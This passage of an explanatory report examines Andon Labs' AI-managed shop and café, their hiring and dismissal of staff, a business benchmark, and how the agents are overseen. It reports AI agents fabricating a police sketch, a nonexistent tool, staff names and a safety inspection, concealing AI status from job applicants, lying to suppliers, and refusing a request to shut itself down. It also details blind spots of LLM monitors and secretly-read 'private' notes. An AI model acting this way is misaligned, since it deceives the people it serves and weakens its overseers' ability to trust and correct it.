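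Most of these jobs have a clear end. Once the electricity is on, for example, the agent can forget how it was connected. Officials and suppliers will also usually write back if something is missing from a form. Ordering bread, however, is never finished. The right amount depends on yesterday's sales and on what is still in the kitchen, and nobody at the bakery knows either figure.

### Costs for people outside the experiment

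The outdoor seating permit also led to the most serious complaint about the café. Mona applied to the Swedish police with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, and officials had to deal with the application. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises Willison's objection that suppliers and police officers spent time on Mona's mistakes without having agreed to take part in an experiment.

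Economists call a burden of this kind an externality, because it falls on somebody outside the deal. Human café owners impose such burdens too when they send in bad drawings or change their orders at the last minute, though a human owner would at least have looked at the street before drawing it. A wholesaler can charge for the trouble or drop the customer, but the police can't easily refuse to read an application.

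Petersson said Andon Labs uses real businesses because AI will be a big part of society, and the company wants to see which ethical questions come up when an AI system employs people. Co-founder Axel Backlund said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that the aim is to understand how models behave in situations that will soon be common. The company's wider concern is when AI systems will be able to acquire resources without human help, since a system with bad goals could spend its profits pursuing them.

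These are good reasons to open a real café, since nobody simulating one would have thought to include the sketch, but they don't justify sending it to the police. Someone at Andon Labs could have read each document addressed to a public authority, stopped the false ones and recorded what Mona had tried to do. The company would have learnt nearly as much about the model, though less about how officials respond. The checks would also have meant more work, which may be why a company testing autonomy would rather avoid them.

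The objection will be stronger if these businesses become more common. An invented sketch is already a nuisance for a licensing office, and a thousand a month would delay everyone else's permits.

### The two businesses in December, and Pion

Andon Labs still listed both the shop and the café on its website in early December 2026, which is weak evidence that they were trading but no evidence of a profit. The latest known results are the September losses. The company said then that both businesses got noticeably better with each new model and that it expected them to make money eventually. The shop's lease runs until 2029, which gives Andon Labs time and a strong financial reason to keep trying.

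In mid-September Andon Labs also offered other people Pion, the software that runs its AI-run businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion lets an owner hand a business to agents with access to email, a telephone, a bank account and a web browser. The company wants to see experiments in many more trades than it could run itself. It admits that large numbers of neglected AI businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

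Andon Labs published the first large test on Pion, Make Me a Million-Bench, on 5 December. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three of the newest models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
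| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The ranking has the same weakness as the headlines about the café. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers, including a Santa Claus actor, because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Someone choosing a manager on these results might well prefer Fable 5.2, which lost more but found customers.

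Fable 5.2 took in about $63 per sale and spent about $156, mostly on advertising. Only 1.7% of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about 26 sales and $1,640, against costs of about $1,710, so the five businesses would have nearly broken even. This leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and of running the model, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

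Three days is a very short trial, and few new businesses make a profit in their first week. The businesses in this trial also paid no shop rent and had no staff. Fable 5.2 could come close to breaking even by writing better advertisements, while Luna would still need six customers an hour.

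## What happened when an AI system hired and dismissed people?

Luna hired three people for Andon Market. One of them was repeatedly late, and Luna let this continue until someone at Andon Labs asked about it. Luna first proposed only a warning, then recommended dismissal in July 2026. Andon Labs announced this in August as the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee, although people carried out the dismissal.

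As an employer, Luna was careless and lenient much more often than it was harsh.

### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Mona hired for the Stockholm café in much the same way, posting job listings, screening résumés, interviewing candidates by phone and making the offers, according to Fortune.

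Short interviews are common for shop jobs. A quick call can show whether someone is polite and free at weekends, but not reliably whether they will arrive on time. A former employer is a better judge of that, but Luna was later willing to hire without hearing from one.

Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, on the grounds that they had no retail experience. This was reasonable, since the students may have been more interested in working for an AI than in selling candles.

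Luna's search for someone to paint the storefront went worse, because it picked a painter based in Afghanistan. The Next Web suspects that Luna chose the wrong country in a location menu on Yelp, a site for finding local businesses, since Afghanistan is near the top of alphabetical lists of countries. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a register of AI incidents, mentions "system errors", which may refer to this mistake. People also choose the wrong country in menus, but most would notice the mistake when they saw the painter's address.

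### What Luna told applicants

Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones before they had read about the role. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* treats this as a deliberate choice Luna made when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

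Luna's reason for not mentioning the AI manager is a good argument for disclosing it. If the fact would make good applicants go elsewhere, it matters to them, and they need to know it before they spend time applying. A human recruiter who left night shifts out of an advertisement for the same reason would be treating applicants badly.

In Luna's defence, the workers' legal employer was a company run by people, and Luna apparently said it was an AI when asked. But someone who hears a fluent voice on the phone has little reason to ask. Andon Labs could have solved the problem by requiring a sentence in every job listing that said Luna was an AI.

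The omission is milder than the false quotes that vending agents gave their simulated suppliers, but in both cases the agent had a goal that was easier to reach if the other side knew less.

### Schedules, cameras and pay

The day after the shop's grand opening, Luna had nobody scheduled to work and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Moneywise reports that Luna once arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised The Decoder's article on the dismissal, adds that Luna approved a seven-day-a-week schedule. In California, a seventh consecutive day of work can entitle an employee to extra pay.

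These mistakes reached the staff directly. In its post for Andon Market's website, Luna listed schedule changes among the decisions no human had approved first. Ordinary scheduling software could have flagged both the empty day and the seven-day week.

Luna could also view still images from a security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it added a stricter rule on phones to the employee handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian", Claw Times reported. A human manager might well have reacted the same way, but a person can't watch the shop floor all day, whereas an AI manager could check an image every minute at little cost. The rule also gained the shop very little, since an employee who uses a phone when there are no customers isn't neglecting anyone.

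SUCCESS (2026) reported that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. For a full-time worker, that comes to about $4,160 a year ($2 × 40 hours × 52 weeks). The gap alone can't show that Luna discriminated, because it had so few employees and the man may have had more experience or asked for higher pay. Andon Labs could test for discrimination by giving the model the same application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and comparing the wages it offers.

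Luna also gave its staff too little authority to do their jobs. In June two visitors from the psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs they bought arrived broken.

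### A rule that nobody applied

One of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity." Others found working for an AI "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The shop had too few workers for these reactions to show what most people would think of such a boss.

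Andon Labs' records support the first employee's description. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Approving the leave may have been sensible. The lateness did more harm, because a shop with one worker stays shut until that worker arrives.

Six days before Luna hired the worker it later dismissed, it wrote an employee handbook that included a rule on lateness. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

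The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals, but those would have been enough for a warning if three of them fell within 30 days.

Barmann also describes how the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. When the worker later announced another trip, Luna replied "STOP", because there was nobody else to look after the shop.

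Luna wrote a new rule after one picture of a phone but did nothing about 17 late arrivals. This is probably because it could respond to the picture at once, whereas seeing a pattern of lateness requires counting late arrivals over several weeks. Andon Labs similarly says that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge for long and at acting without a prompt. A simple timesheet program could have counted the late arrivals and alerted Luna to the third one.

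### How the dismissal came about

Perrigo (2026) broke the story in TIME on 14 August with *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, the same day Andon Labs published its own account. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

1. An Andon Labs employee asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal, and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

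2. Luna found its rule, noticed the pattern of lateness and proposed a warning. TechFeed describes a verbal warning, while 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME article, describes something more formal, such as a meeting or a written notice.

3. The Andon Labs employee replied that people had already held several formal conversations with the worker, without success. According to TechFeed, these had included a written warning.

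4. Luna reviewed the full record and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised telling the worker in a conversation, which meant that a person would have to do it.

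Barmann describes a larger role for Luna in the last step, writing that it informed both the worker and the other staff. Luna may have prepared the process and written to the other staff while a person spoke to the worker.

The Next Web also reports that Luna itself had been giving warnings and arranging extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' count of 27 late arrivals and no warnings. More likely, people at Andon Labs gave the warnings, and Luna had no information about them until the third step.

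The sources also disagree about which Claude model was in charge. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Opus 4.8, and neither is clearly more reliable. Both could be right if Andon Labs opened the shop with Sonnet 4.6 and upgraded later, as it did with Claudius. In that case, the model that failed to look up the handbook was not the one that wrote it.

### Did Luna decide or agree?

Andon Labs presents the dismissal as Luna's decision but acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge". There is a reasonable case for this view. Luna had written the rule, and the information it received in the third step was relevant because the handbook allows dismissal only if the lateness continues after a warning. Luna was right to propose a warning while it believed that nobody had given one, and dismissal became a reasonable proposal once it learnt otherwise. Human managers also change their minds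 when a colleague shows them a file they hadn't seen. Luna also gathered the other complaints itself and offered a milder option.

Barmann thought the people behind the project had led Luna to its decision. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* likewise calls the Andon Labs employee's question a leading one, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes Luna as "agreeing" to dismissal after further prompting. A request to look for grounds for dismissal suggests that the person asking has dismissal in mind. If Luna then proposes a warning and is told that warnings haven't worked, dismissal is the only obvious answer left. A sycophantic model would probably give that answer regardless of how it judged the evidence.

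The message was both a relevant fact and a strong hint, so the conversation can't show which of the two changed Luna's recommendation. It does show that people chose the worker, the moment and the question. By then, they had apparently also gone through most of the disciplinary process without Luna. Luna judged the case when asked, but wouldn't have considered it if Andon Labs hadn't raised it.

Luna also had no delegated authority to dismiss anyone in this case, since its recommendation took effect only after people had accepted it. Andon Labs told TIME that it would intervene only if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but its staff intervened because Luna wasn't making a decision.

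Andon Labs could have run a better test by asking Luna a neutral question, such as whether the shop had any staffing problems, and putting the record of earlier warnings in Luna's files. It could also have hinted against dismissal, for example by mentioning that everyone at the company liked the worker. If Luna had still recommended dismissal, it would be much easier to call the decision its own.

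### The same case with seven models

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models. Four recommended dismissal every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs hasn't explained why. The other two presumably gave mixed answers. Andon Labs found that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently.

Each model was run only three times, and a model that recommended dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. The chance of four out of seven such models doing this is below 1%, so the models as a group did lean towards dismissal. The link with capability is much less certain, because moving one or two models from one group to the other could remove it.

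After Andon Labs published the results, a user of the social network X predicted that GPT-4o wouldn't dismiss the worker. Andon Labs tested this, and GPT-4o recommended dismissal in only 20% of its runs. This helps answer who made the decision, because GPT-4o was notorious for sycophancy. If the models recommended dismissal mainly to agree with the overseer, GPT-4o should have done so more often than the others. Its lower rate is some evidence that the newer models were responding to the worker's record. However, GPT-4o may simply have been nice to everyone, including the worker.

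If the replays contained the same two messages from Andon Labs' staff, then, like the original conversation, they show how models answer once someone has raised dismissal, but not whether any model would have raised it unprompted.

### An applicant without references

Luna then had to find a replacement, and it quickly recommended an applicant who had missed the first scheduled interview and had changed jobs often. Andon Labs also gave this decision to the seven models, again running each one three times.

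| Stage | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| First assessment of the applicant | 21 recommended hiring |
| After a reminder of the dismissed worker's problems | 18 wanted to check references first |
| After nobody could reach the references | 17 still recommended hiring |

The models treated the frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. Luna itself reached none of the applicant's references, but it arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required that at least one reference be confirmed. None was, and the applicant didn't get the job.

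The previous worker had failed to stay punctual, and the references were supposed to show whether the applicant would be punctual for months. A good trial shift is also evidence, and a shop owner might reasonably trust it more than a stranger's praise, but most people can be punctual for one shift.

Most of the models therefore accepted a sensible policy and then dropped it as soon as it became inconvenient. Claudius did the same when it announced the end of discount codes and then offered them again within days. The remedy is probably also the same, with software blocking any job offer until someone has recorded a reference.

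The models disagreed about dismissing the worker, but all of them initially wanted to hire the applicant. Andon Labs tested only one applicant, so the result doesn't show whether the models can tell good applicants from bad ones. Giving them a strong and a weak application for the same job would be more informative. Luna rejected the students, which suggests that it can turn people down when they fail a simple requirement, such as retail experience, but spotting that someone may be unreliable takes more suspicion.

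### Was the lenient boss a kind one?

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and that the experiment hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless. But he also told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them.

The replays only weakly support this worry. Recommending dismissal for someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, after several warnings, isn't ruthless. A real test would use a case where dismissal is profitable but unfair, such as a good employee who is about to take a long sick leave. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, some models refused refunds and lied to suppliers to make more money, which is some reason to run that test before an AI manager can dismiss people without human review.

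LobsterBlog attributes Luna's leniency to its training, much as Anthropic did with Claudius's discounts. That may be right, but the leniency didn't clearly benefit the worker. According to 凤凰网, employees said Luna had told them not to worry too much about being late. Someone who hears this from the boss could reasonably conclude that the handbook no longer applies. Andon Labs' conversations with the worker should have corrected that impression, and Petersson said the policy had been clearly stated. Still, the worker was getting conflicting messages from the company and the manager. A stricter boss would have given a warning after the third late arrival, when the worker still had a good chance of keeping the job.

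## How much authority did the AI managers have, and who watched them?

Luna and Mona, which ran Andon Labs' shop and café in 2026, had more authority than any of the other AI managers. Both could spend real money, make deals with suppliers and offer people jobs. Andon Labs watched them, paid for their mistakes and could stop them at any time.

The table ranks the systems roughly by how much they could do without another person deciding.

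| AI system | Which decisions? | What money? | Could it bind the business? | Who could overrule it? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Andon Market | Stock, prices, hours, hiring | $100,000 budget; people approved large purchases | Yes, for orders and art deals, but not the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Mona, Stockholm café | Menu, prices, suppliers, hiring | Just over $21,000 | Yes, for supplier accounts, but not the lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
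| Agents in Make Me a Million-Bench | Which business to start, prices, advertising | $1,000 per business | Yes, for sales and advertising | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs |
| Claudius at the Wall Street Journal | Stock and prices | Up to $80 an order in the second version | Small orders only | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The companies involved |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash at Anthropic | Stock, prices, refunds | Little without a human check | Mostly promises to customers | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The same two companies |
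| Kyle, HurumoAI | Which investors to approach | No reported budget | No reported contract | Evan Ratliff | HurumoAI |
| VITAL | Could block investments, according to the firm | None | No | The human directors | Deep Knowledge Ventures |
| Tang Yu | Possibly routine approvals, such as leave | No published budget | No published power | NetDragon's executives | NetDragon |
| SKAI | One board vote, of disputed force | None alone | No | The state, as sole shareholder | Samruk-Kazyna |
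| Alicia T. | One vote in a unit's management team | No reported budget | No reported power | The unit's head | Tieto |
| Mika | Possibly the choice of artists | No published budget | No published power | Dictador's executives | Dictador |
| Aiden Insight | None; it gave advice | None | No | IHC's board | IHC |

Some of these rankings are debatable. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench thought up their own businesses, which is closer to a chief executive's job than anything Luna did, but they had little money and only about three days. VITAL ranks above Tang Yu because stopping an investment matters more than granting a day's leave.

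An AI's title is a poor guide to its place in the order of authority. Tang Yu and Mika had the title of chief executive, but each probably had less power than Claudius, which ran a vending machine. The evidence is better for the working experiments, where customers, journalists and employees saw some of the decisions take effect. The evidence for the lower rows comes mostly from company statements.

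Lichtenberg reported that Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, refused when a Fortune employee asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The refusal isn't especially alarming, because Andon Labs can stop the software without Vendo's consent, and a shop that let any customer shut down its manager would be easy to sabotage.

### A person between the agent and the outside world

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic did not give Claudius access to payments, so that it always had to check with a person before buying anything. Andon Labs had a similar rule for its other office machines, which prevented anyone from getting a MacBook for $5.

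A human reviewer also stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms. According to Andon Labs, the agent described its snack business as "a B2B services company", said it was developing a service to find algorithms for clients, and asked to discuss licensing terms. The email contained nothing dangerous, so a filter for harmful content would probably have let it through, but a person could see that a vending machine business had no use for the algorithms.

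Requiring approval didn't stop the agent from selling $50,000 of credit for no money, because the agent made that deal in chat. Small purchases can also escape a check meant for large ones. The Next Web reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. The order was probably too cheap to count as significant. Either nobody reviewed Mona's application to the Swedish police, or the reviewer didn't notice that its sketch of the street was made up.

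Checking every decision would take a lot of time. According to Luna, it makes dozens a day. If there were 40 and each took a person three minutes to check, one shop would need two hours of checking a day, and twenty shops would need 40 hours, or five people working full time. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company by one of its investors, lists a team of eight.

The same profile includes the company's claim that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". But the company used human approval, and said in 2025 that it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand manipulation. These positions can both be right, because eight people can check the purchases of a few vending machines but not those of thousands of businesses.

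### Who reads the messages?

In August 2025 Andon Labs had more than 500 users, few enough for its staff to read almost every customer conversation. But the agents also produced reasoning, instructions to their tools and messages to one another, far too much text for people to read. Someone who reads only the chat may see an agent promise an order is on its way without knowing the agent never placed it.

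Andon Labs therefore has other language models monitor the agents as they work and report obvious harm or clear signs that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. To save money, the monitoring models read only short stretches of messages at a time. The stretches overlap to reduce the chance of splitting an incident in two.

Suppose each stretch has 20 messages and a new one starts every 15 messages, so the first covers messages 1 to 20 and the second covers 16 to 35. Any incident that spans six or fewer consecutive messages will appear whole in at least one stretch. But if an agent promises a refund in message 10 and denies it in message 200, no monitor will see both messages. Andon Labs acknowledges that monitors with so little context often can't tell whether an agent's statements are true.

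To find problems that develop slowly, Andon Labs periodically has a reasoning model check longer records for misbehaviour. The model reads them in overlapping pieces, each as large as its context window allows. This review could detect the broken promise about the refund, but only after the customer had lost the money.

A later review also depends on what the record contains. A reviewer who relied on Luna's notes would have missed about two-thirds of one worker's late arrivals. If the reviewing model resembles the agent, it may miss the same things the agent missed, as Cash did when it supervised Claudius.

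Andon Labs also asks its agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions. It lets them keep notes and tells them that nobody else can see them, although people and monitoring models read them. This method works only if the agent believes the notes are private. Andon Labs has described it publicly, so newer models may have learnt about it in training. The company also accepts that a more capable model could realise that its writing is monitored and leave out its real motives.

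Andon Labs hasn't published how many incidents its monitoring misses, so how well it works is unclear. The company could find out by inserting known violations into old records and counting how many each method catches.

### Invented tools, colleagues and inspections

In three conversations in the same Andon Labs report, one of the founders asked an agent about its procedures and the agent made something up. This suggests that an owner with little time can't rely on just asking an AI manager whether everything is in order.

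An agent running on GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a script to log in to the company's Amazon account and put items in the shopping cart. The script supposedly stopped at the last page, where a person had to click to place the order. When Backlund asked for details, the agent gave the tool's name, its inputs and a 15-minute expiry time for its links, although the tool didn't exist. Backlund accused the agent of lying and mentioned possible penalties, including shutdown. The agent promised to stop preparing carts in advance, but never admitted that it couldn't prepare them.

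The agent's story included one real safeguard: a person did have to approve purchases. An owner who asked only about approval would have received a correct answer and might have trusted the rest of the story. Backlund was suspicious because he knew which tools the company had given the agent.

Petersson had a similar conversation about prices with an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. The agent claimed that a four-person pricing and finance team made sure prices were fair, and that at least two members reviewed every change. When Petersson asked for their names, the agent reasoned that it had no real names to give and shouldn't fabricate any. It then gave him four invented ones, including a compliance officer called Maria Chen.

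An agent running on the same model also fabricated a safety inspection. Petersson asked whether it had found the latest monthly report, which didn't exist. It considered saying that it didn't have the file, but sent a false link and a summary instead. According to the summary, an inspection on 31 July 2025 had found no fire hazards, and someone had fixed minor wear on the cabinet's hinges.

It is hard to tell whether the agent in the Amazon case was lying, because Andon Labs published none of the agent's reasoning from that conversation, and the agent may have hallucinated the tool. The case against gpt-oss-20b is stronger, because its reasoning shows that it knew it lacked the names and the report. Petersson asked as if the report existed, which probably encouraged the agent to play along, but an insurer or a landlord might ask the same way.

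Andon Labs says nearly all the deception it found involved inventing something to please a customer. An agent can also try to please its owner, so sycophancy can lead to false reassurance as easily as to discounts for customers. Newer models may invent things less often, but in 2026 Vendo still recorded purchases it hadn't made. Owners need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the bank's list of payments or a certificate sent directly by the inspector.

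### Luna's account of its own job

Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote a post for Andon Market's website replying to sceptics on Hacker News, an online forum. One had asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from people's. Luna instead gave examples, writing that it had, among other things, approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that week without prior human approval. It said it asked "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs, when a tool broke or it was uncertain about strategy.

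This is plausible and consistent with reports that people approved significant purchases, since an order of greeting cards is usually small. But visitors would need Andon Labs' records to find out who approved the items they see on the shelves.

Other claims in the post are less convincing. Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire employees, but when it later recommended a dismissal, people made the final decision. It also said revenue was growing but gave no figures, and many shops see revenue grow in their first two weeks.

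Employees have confirmed parts of the story. One told Sources that Luna interviewed her by phone and revealed only towards the end that it was an AI, which she found jarring. Another confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. Their accounts are useful evidence of what Luna did, but they probably didn't see the messages that Andon Labs staff sent Luna beforehand.

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said in June 2026 that the company's businesses had no human decision-makers. This is a stronger claim than Luna's, but Luna's account is more credible because it mentions a Board that handles some of the difficult questions.

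### The employer, the tenant and the payer

Andon Labs signed the leases for both the shop and the café. PYMNTS reported that the company then handed the café to Mona. If either business can't pay its rent, the landlord can claim the money from Andon Labs. The company also employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so a worker whom Luna underpaid would have an ordinary claim against it.

The people who fitted out the shop had less protection. Blooloop reports that Luna used gig workers, paying the painters after they finished, and found a contractor to build the furniture. The guarantee of regular pay doesn't seem to cover these workers, though they could presumably have claimed unpaid bills from Andon Labs, because Luna was acting for the company.

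Public authorities also provide some oversight. Petersson said the Stockholm café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. The result is reassuring about the workplace, but it doesn't show how much Mona contributed to it.

Andon Labs pays the shop's losses. Its founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-written entry in a public register, treats the losses as harm caused by an AI system and classifies the case as an incident. The harm is unusual because the company that suffered it set up the experiment and expected some losses.

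The Next Web argues that liability will be harder to settle when nobody takes responsibility for the agent. Pion, the software Andon Labs now offers to others, may make that more likely. An owner who hands a business to an agent and stops paying attention would probably still be liable, but might not know what the agent had agreed to or have the money to pay a claim.

### What human approval hides

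A blocked action is good evidence of an agent's judgement. The unsent email shows almost as clearly as a sent one would that the agent misunderstood its business. But it can't show what would have happened next, such as whether the agent would have noticed its mistake or signed a licence the snack business couldn't afford.

Human help can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Andon Labs found in 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. Anthropic wrote that the agents in its second phase still needed "a great deal of human support". Some of this was physical work, such as stacking shelves, which has little to do with an agent's judgement. But people also had to step in when the agents got into trouble with customers, and a business that ran on its own would have had to bear the consequences of those mistakes.

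Suppose two AI-managed shops each make a profit of $500 in a month, and every human correction saves $20. If people corrected two decisions in one shop and 60 in the other, the first would have made $460 without help and the second would have lost $700. The two AI managers would look equally good to anyone who saw only the profits. Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published a count of corrections for its shop or café.

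Petersson has suggested that large companies let an AI system run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where it fails. This is safe because the AI system's decisions don't take effect, but it also never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. If it forgets to order bread, the real café will still have bread the next morning. Letting an agent spend a small budget freely, as with the $80 orders at the Wall Street Journal, is riskier but gives better evidence of how it copes alone.

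### Are the experiments marketing?

Barmann, who called Andon Market a marketing tool, admitted that reporting on it helps Andon Labs. The shop probably does promote the company, among its other effects. For instance, an ordinary checkout would work just as well, but customers have to phone Luna to pay because, according to Sources, Andon Labs wants them to experience buying from an AI.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the attention. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, an undated essay about the company, Petersson writes that it sells mainly to researchers and that safety start-ups like it often have few potential customers. Several of the largest AI developers are in San Francisco, so a shop there is a good advertisement even if it sells very little. Anthropic, which makes the model behind Luna, also benefits. A competent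 Luna would help sell that model, and openness about Luna's mistakes supports Anthropic's reputation for caution.

The founders have replied that they don't want to build a worldwide chain of AI-run shops. They said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they run the shop because "we believe this future is coming regardless". They may be sincere, but outsiders can't check whether that is their real motive.

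A better reply is that the companies publish their failures, such as an agent giving away its stock, which firms don't normally do when they advertise. But this argument works better for Anthropic than for Andon Labs, which sells tests and so benefits when they find faults. Failures can also become publicity. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) used the newsroom trial, in which reporters had quickly manipulated the agent, as background for the shop's opening.

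Some of the results can be checked. The Wall Street Journal's trial is the best example, because the journalists dealt with the agent themselves and wrote their own account. Andon Labs lists the sales and losses of each business in Make Me a Million-Bench and links to each one's website. Five of the businesses made 11 sales and lost $1,013 between them, an average loss of about $203, which matches the average reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone can visit the websites, but the sales figures come from Andon Labs.

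Readers can judge from the conversations in the 2025 safety report whether an agent was lying. But Andon Labs chose which conversations to publish and left out messages it considered irrelevant, so the published ones give little idea of how common the failures were.

Andon Labs has also criticised Anthropic, its best-known partner. Petersson told Sources that Claude models "love to do price cartels" in simulations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean". This suggests that the company doesn't simply flatter its customers, as some might suspect. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the GPT-5.5 results to mock Anthropic, so criticism of one customer can still give another useful publicity.

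Moneywise reported that Petr Lebedev, the first customer at Andon Market, wished for "more democratic oversight" of powerful AI companies. For now, the companies that run the experiments do most of the oversight and decide which records to release. Andon Labs could let an outside auditor read all the records from one week at the shop, including each message its staff sent to Luna, and count how many of that week's decisions Luna made alone.
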